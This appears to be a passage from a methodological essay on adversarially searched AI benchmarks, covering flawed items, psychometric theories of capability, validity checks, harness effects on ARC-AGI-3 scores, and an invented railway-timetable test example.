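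The share of failures that involve defective items is lower where models still fail many valid items. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,250 questions about images and found 695 that all 12 of its models failed. Human reviewers confirmed defects in 27.8% of those. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images chosen because a model misclassified them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, for the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors on this collection were on images flagged as mislabelled.

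The formula assumes that models always fail flawed items, but they sometimes pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. Such a task favours models that saw the original fix in training. Other flaws make a task too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken, some because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The best reported score was 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. The more conservative of the two reviews counted 200 broken tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 56 of them, which an audit of failures alone would miss.

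### Separating the search from the score

These problems suggest a procedure for building a test by search:

1. **Reserve some models.** Before the search starts, decide which models will guide it and which will only take the finished test. The reserved ones should include other model families, since related models share weaknesses.
2. **Search and freeze.** Record every candidate and every attempt, including the successes. Then fix the list of items.
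3. **Score again.** Give the target fresh attempts to measure how hard the items are for it, and use the reserved models to measure transfer of difficulty. Filtering the items again on these results would restart the problem, as happened when LiveCodeBench-Plus ranked the same eight models whose pass rates had decided its contents.
4. **Audit by hand.** Reviewers should examine the failures and a random sample of the successes.
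5. **Publish the search.** Report how many candidates the program tried, how many attempts each received, how many each check removed, and the exact rule for keeping an item.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) divides failures into three categories that are useful for the audit: *model errors*, *grader errors* and *benchmark errors* (a defective question or reference answer). If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen failures and find no flawed items, the share of flawed items among all failures is probably below 5%.

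Reviewers can use statistics to find suspicious items. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a statistical model to many LLMs' answers to flag items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Even 3% would be too many for a search against a very strong target, so the audit should also include unflagged items.

The more candidates a search tests, the more items can look hard by chance. If a target solves each of 1,000 items 80% of the time, it will on average solve 27 of them at most once in four attempts. A search that reports 27 such items from 1,000 candidates may therefore have found no real weaknesses.

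Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, followed much of this procedure when they selected questions about everyday life in Taiwan. From 2,665 questions, they kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong, and they reported which models they used, the selection rule and the date. They also repeated the selection with six models and tested the one left out. Models of middling ability scored within about three points of the six models' average. Qwen3.8-27B, which had played no part in the selection, scored 72.0% on all the questions and 59.0% on the selected ones.

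Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection preserved the ranking, but their figures also show a small bias against the seven models whose answers were used to select the questions. All seven had answered the 969 discarded questions correctly, so each lost 969 correct answers. Qwen lost only about 918, because it had got some of those questions wrong. If one of the seven had matched Qwen's 72.0% on the full set, it would have dropped to 56.0%, three points below Qwen. The seven models' published scores match their original results minus the discarded questions, so they appear to be based on the same answers used to select the questions.

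Selection may also have raised the share of flawed questions. The best model now scores 91.6% on the selected set and gets about 142 questions wrong. If 2% of the original questions (53) were flawed and every model failed them, all of them would have been selected and would account for more than a third of those errors.

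## What a searched test can say about capability

Even when every item on a searched test is sound and every score comes from fresh attempts, a low score can mean several things. Let p(x, s) be the probability that a model succeeds at item x under setup s, which covers the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the time for reasoning. People use searched tests to support five kinds of claim:

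| Claim | What it says about p | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails this item | p(x, s) is low for one item | A correct answer and fresh attempts |
| Some item in a given class makes it fail | p(x, s) is low for at least one item in the class | One such item and a check that it belongs to the class |
| It fails at some rate in use | 1 − p(x, s) has a certain average over the items users bring | A sample of those items |
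| It is weaker than another model | Its average p is lower than the other model's | Items chosen without regard to either model's failures, and comparable setups |
| It lacks an ability | p(x, s) is low on items that require the ability, under every reasonable setup | Evidence that the items require the ability and that the model had a fair chance |

A search directly supports the claims about single items and classes, because it produces an item the model fails. The class only has to matter to someone, such as contracts a lawyer might see.

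Estimating how often a model fails in use requires a *reference distribution*, the population of items to which the score should generalise. The average score on a searched test describes a population that the search created. In theory, an analyst could correct for this by weighting each item by D(x)/Q(x), where D(x) is how often the item comes up in use and Q(x) is how often the search would save it. But when a language model writes the questions, nobody knows either number. Weighting also can't account for kinds of item that the search never saved.

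A search gives even weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. It looks for items with the lowest p under one fixed setup, whereas a model lacks the ability only if p would stay low on those items under any setup anyone could try. If the model had nowhere to write notes, for example, the search will tend to collect items on which notes would help.

### The case for searched difficulty

Average scores can hide serious failures. Suppose an assistant mishandles one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of those it receives. A random test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and a test would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including one. If the assistant handles a million requests a day, it makes this mistake about 100 times daily. A search can find the fault with far fewer items if near misses help guide it. People who want the assistant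 to fail can run the same search, however rare the request is in ordinary use.

A checked counterexample also refutes some claims of reliability. Suppose a developer claims that a model solves every item in some class at least 99% of the time. A search finds a suspicious item, and the model fails it in three of ten fresh attempts. If the claim were true, the probability of three or more failures would be about 1 in 9,000. This holds even though the search tried thousands of other items first, because the ten new attempts played no part in choosing this one. The item would not refute the weaker claim that the model succeeds 99% of the time on average across the class.

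Finally, a saturated test cannot separate the leading models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks but left four benchmarks out of their analysis because the best model barely outscored the median model on them. Automated search often takes fewer resources than other ways of replacing such tests.

None of these arguments requires the searched items to be typical, but treating the average score on them as a measure of capability does.

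### What the score is supposed to measure

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only once the evaluator has said what capability is and how the items relate to it. Most evaluators leave this unstated. When they report an average, they implicitly adopt classical test theory, in which a score is the model's true level plus random error, and the true level is its average success over the distribution of questions. For a searched test, that distribution is whatever items the search happened to save, so "capability" would mean success on the results of one particular search, which is not what evaluators want to measure.

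Under item response theory, capability is an estimated ability. In the two-parameter version, the estimate from a fixed set of items depends on the total discrimination of the items a model solves. If two models each solve five of ten items, but the first solves five with a discrimination of 2 and the second solves five with a discrimination of 1, their totals are 10 and 5, and the first gets the higher estimate. The theory can work for a test full of hard items, but it works less well for items selected for one model's failures, because it assumes that a model's errors on different items are unrelated once its ability is known.

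A third approach, the *cognitive diagnostic model*, treats capability as a list of separate skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. A model that has every required skill still fails occasionally (a *slip*), and one that lacks a skill sometimes succeeds (a *guess*). Because of slips, a harder item can be weaker evidence of a missing skill than an easier one. Suppose the slip rate on an item is 10% and the guess rate is 20%. A failure is then 0.8/0.1, or 8, times as likely from a model that lacks a skill as from one that has them all. If a search finds an item so cluttered that even a skilled model slips 70% of the time, the ratio drops to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, and failing the item is almost no evidence that a skill is missing.

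*Bayesian network skill models* add links between skills, so mastering one can depend on mastering another. Jo and Wilson also describe models that use response time, though an AI system's speed depends largely on hardware and server load. They think the number of reasoning tokens might be more informative.

To show that the choice matters, they tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, including spotting sarcasm and recommending similar films. The average score and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, which Jo and Wilson put down to its easier questions. (This explanation requires the two tasks' difficulties to be on a common scale.)

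The two skill-based theories disagreed more. In the simpler one, bad film recommendations could only lower a model's estimated social reasoning. The other, a network, also included world knowledge, which could account for many of the same errors, and it gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning. A reader could therefore conclude from the same answers that a model was bad at understanding people or that it didn't know enough about films, depending on which theory the analyst used.

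### When a search picks the wording

Jo and Wilson also asked each question in 20 versions with different instructions and formatting. For the same model and task, accuracy on the original wording was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the average over the other wordings, by up to 15 percentage points. On a causal judgment task, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original wording, but scored lower than it when results were averaged over wordings. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences were about 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on hard science questions.

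They write the observed score on a question as

φ = θ + w(x) + ε,

where θ is the model's true level on the question, w(x) is the effect of wording x and ε is chance. (They use a different letter for the wording effect.) To recover θ, an evaluator has to assume that w averages to zero over natural wordings.

A search that rewrites questions deliberately breaks this assumption by keeping the wordings with the lowest w. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time on average over natural wordings, and the search finds a wording on which it scores 55%. Fresh attempts will confirm the 55% because this wording really is harder. They remove the bad luck in ε but not the effect of selecting for low w. The 55% is therefore accurate for that wording but underestimates the model's level on the question. To measure how far the weakness extends, the evaluator can write new paraphrases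 of the saved item, without testing them on the target first, and report the average over those as well.

Jo and Wilson consider the reply that benchmarks are engineering tools and do not need a theory, so a score is good enough if it helps developers improve a model. This seems right for a team that reads the failures a search finds and fixes them one by one, since the team needs the items and not the score. It is no longer right when somebody publishes the score as a measure of progress. Another reply is that a test should predict results in use, whether or not anyone can say which skill it measures. That standard is especially hard for a searched test to meet, because its items do not come from use.

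One proposal is an Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory. For a searched test, the card should also state the target and the rule for saving items.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists check what a test measures in two standard ways. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different things. For example, a reasoning test should rank models much as other reasoning tests do, and less like tests of factual knowledge.

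No AI benchmark is accepted as a standard for checking the others, so Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared every pair. They first excluded the four saturated benchmarks and four more on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings, which left 48. Safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias, often ranked models quite differently. Capability benchmarks agreed better, but those for different concepts often agreed as closely as those for the same concept, with the exception of summarisation.

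They found much the same in the individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether models would get held-out items right, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They compared the two sets of predictions by AUC, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, separate scores should predict better.

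| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also declines harmless ones. The method clearly separates these two types of benchmark. But two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than reasoning benchmarks differed from knowledge benchmarks.

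Tests of knowledge and reasoning could rank models similarly even if the two abilities were distinct, because larger and better-trained models tend to be better at both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Their results still show that a high correlation with reasoning benchmarks is weak evidence that a new test measures reasoning in particular.

In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, and free answers scored by a judge model.

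Some benchmarks appeared to measure something other than what their labels indicated. BBQ asks about social situations in which a stereotype suggests an answer but the text does not support one. Its accuracy score is supposed to measure bias, yet its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model may pick the stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it fails to recognize that the text leaves the question open.

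### Applying these checks to a searched test

Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers, so the makers of a new test can run some of the same models on it and compare the rankings fairly cheaply. For a searched test, they should leave out the target model and its close relatives, because the search has lowered their scores.

They should also run the seed items. Suppose a search rewrites contract questions meant to test reasoning. These invented figures are average correlations with existing benchmarks:

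| Items | Reasoning benchmarks | Comprehension benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed items | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Searched items | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The searched items correlate more strongly with comprehension than with reasoning, by 0.25, while the seed items correlated more strongly with reasoning. The search has probably made the contracts harder to read without making the reasoning harder. The seed and searched items have the same format, so format can't explain the change.

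Noise could lower both correlations, particularly if most models score near zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests (how well each would agree with a second version of itself). If the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.9 will look like 0.54. Comparing the rankings from two random halves of the searched test estimates its reliability, and the test's makers should do this before they interpret anything else. In the invented example, noise could explain the fall from 0.72 to 0.45 but not the rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

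Some searches are designed to select against convergent validity. AutoBencher's novelty term rewards topics on which models rank differently from what existing benchmarks predict. A low correlation with those benchmarks could therefore mean that the search found a neglected ability, or only that it selected noise. New questions on the same topic, written without the search, would help show which, as the crowdworkers' questions did for Fordism.

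### The setup and the date

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a limit can depend on test conditions. It consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and the score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, calibrated the difficulty with human players and did not search for models' failures.

The foundation uses two versions of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard version carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

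| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figures come from an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same two figures, along with both Gemini figures and the standard score for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but the setup is very unlikely to be the standard one.

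Of the November models, Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2 on the adapted one. Both rankings are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one to see what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. But it is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one.

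The setup can also affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of how a claim of inability can go wrong. The Decoder reported that when the model scored 7.78% in July, the official harness had discarded its reasoning after every action. The score had looked like good evidence that the model could not work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether the test was fair. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a different harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In this harness, a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6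 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights.

Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This generous rule explains part of that rise, but it can't account for most of an 82-point difference. A more serious complication is that the harness supplied the strategy. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could infer the rules and plan when its software organised the work, but not that it would have organised the work that way unaided.

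A fair chance therefore means enough help to remove irrelevant obstacles, but not so much that the help replaces the ability being tested. At a minimum, the evaluator should allow reasoning and adequate time. HARDEN's experiments did not meet this standard because Kumaran and colleagues switched off the target models' reasoning mode. The model should also succeed on control items that have the same format but do not require the ability. Demand ratings like those of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues can help match the control items to the test items. Further training is a separate matter. Training on evolved tasks raised gpt-oss-20b's pass rate, but this does not show that the untrained model already had the skill.

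Even a well-supported limit applies only to one model version, setup and date. It is still true that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.78% on the standard setup, but the broader claim that frontier models can't play these games held for less than two months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for experiments on how AI affects people's work, recommends stating the population, task, comparison and period in the claim itself and adding that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. The same practice would improve claims based on searched tests.

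### Five claims about one invented test

Suppose a company builds a test of railway questions. Each question includes a timetable and asks for the earliest possible arrival, and a route-finding program calculates the correct answer. A search through 5,000 candidate questions keeps 200 that model A tends to fail. On fresh attempts, A gets 22% right and model B, from another company, gets 41%. Reviewers find no flawed questions.

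Before the fresh attempts, the company picks one question to publish, in which the traveller changes trains at 00:15. Model A then fails all ten attempts. The company can say that A fails this question under this setup, with a true pass rate very probably below 26%. The timetable lists only 14 trains in the operator's usual format, so the result also shows that A can fail on short, ordinary timetables. It would disprove any promise by A's developer that the model never misreads them.

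The 78% failure rate on the saved questions doesn't measure how often travellers get bad advice. To measure that, the company draws 1,000 questions at random from a travel site's log, and A fails 30 of them, or 3%. Questions about journeys past midnight make up only 2% of the log, but when the company draws 400 of those at random, A fails 60%. They therefore account for 1.2 of the 3 percentage points. The company could not have estimated either failure rate from the search, but the search led it to sample journeys past midnight separately.

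Model B is not necessarily better, despite its lead of 19 points, because the search targeted A. On the 1,000 questions from the log, A gets 97% right and B 95%. On the 400 night journeys, A gets 40% and B 55%. B seems stronger on travel past midnight, and A on the site's usual mix of questions. A search against B might well find a weak spot that A does not share.

A's score on the night journeys rises from 40% to 46% when the company gives it more time to think, and to 93% when the company then prints the date beside each departure. The model can evidently do the arithmetic but often treats 00:15 as earlier on the same day, so the low score does not show that A cannot reason about times past midnight. The company would have had good evidence that this version of A lacked that ability if the score had stayed near 40% with dates, extra time and a calculator, while A solved the same timetables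 shifted to the afternoon.
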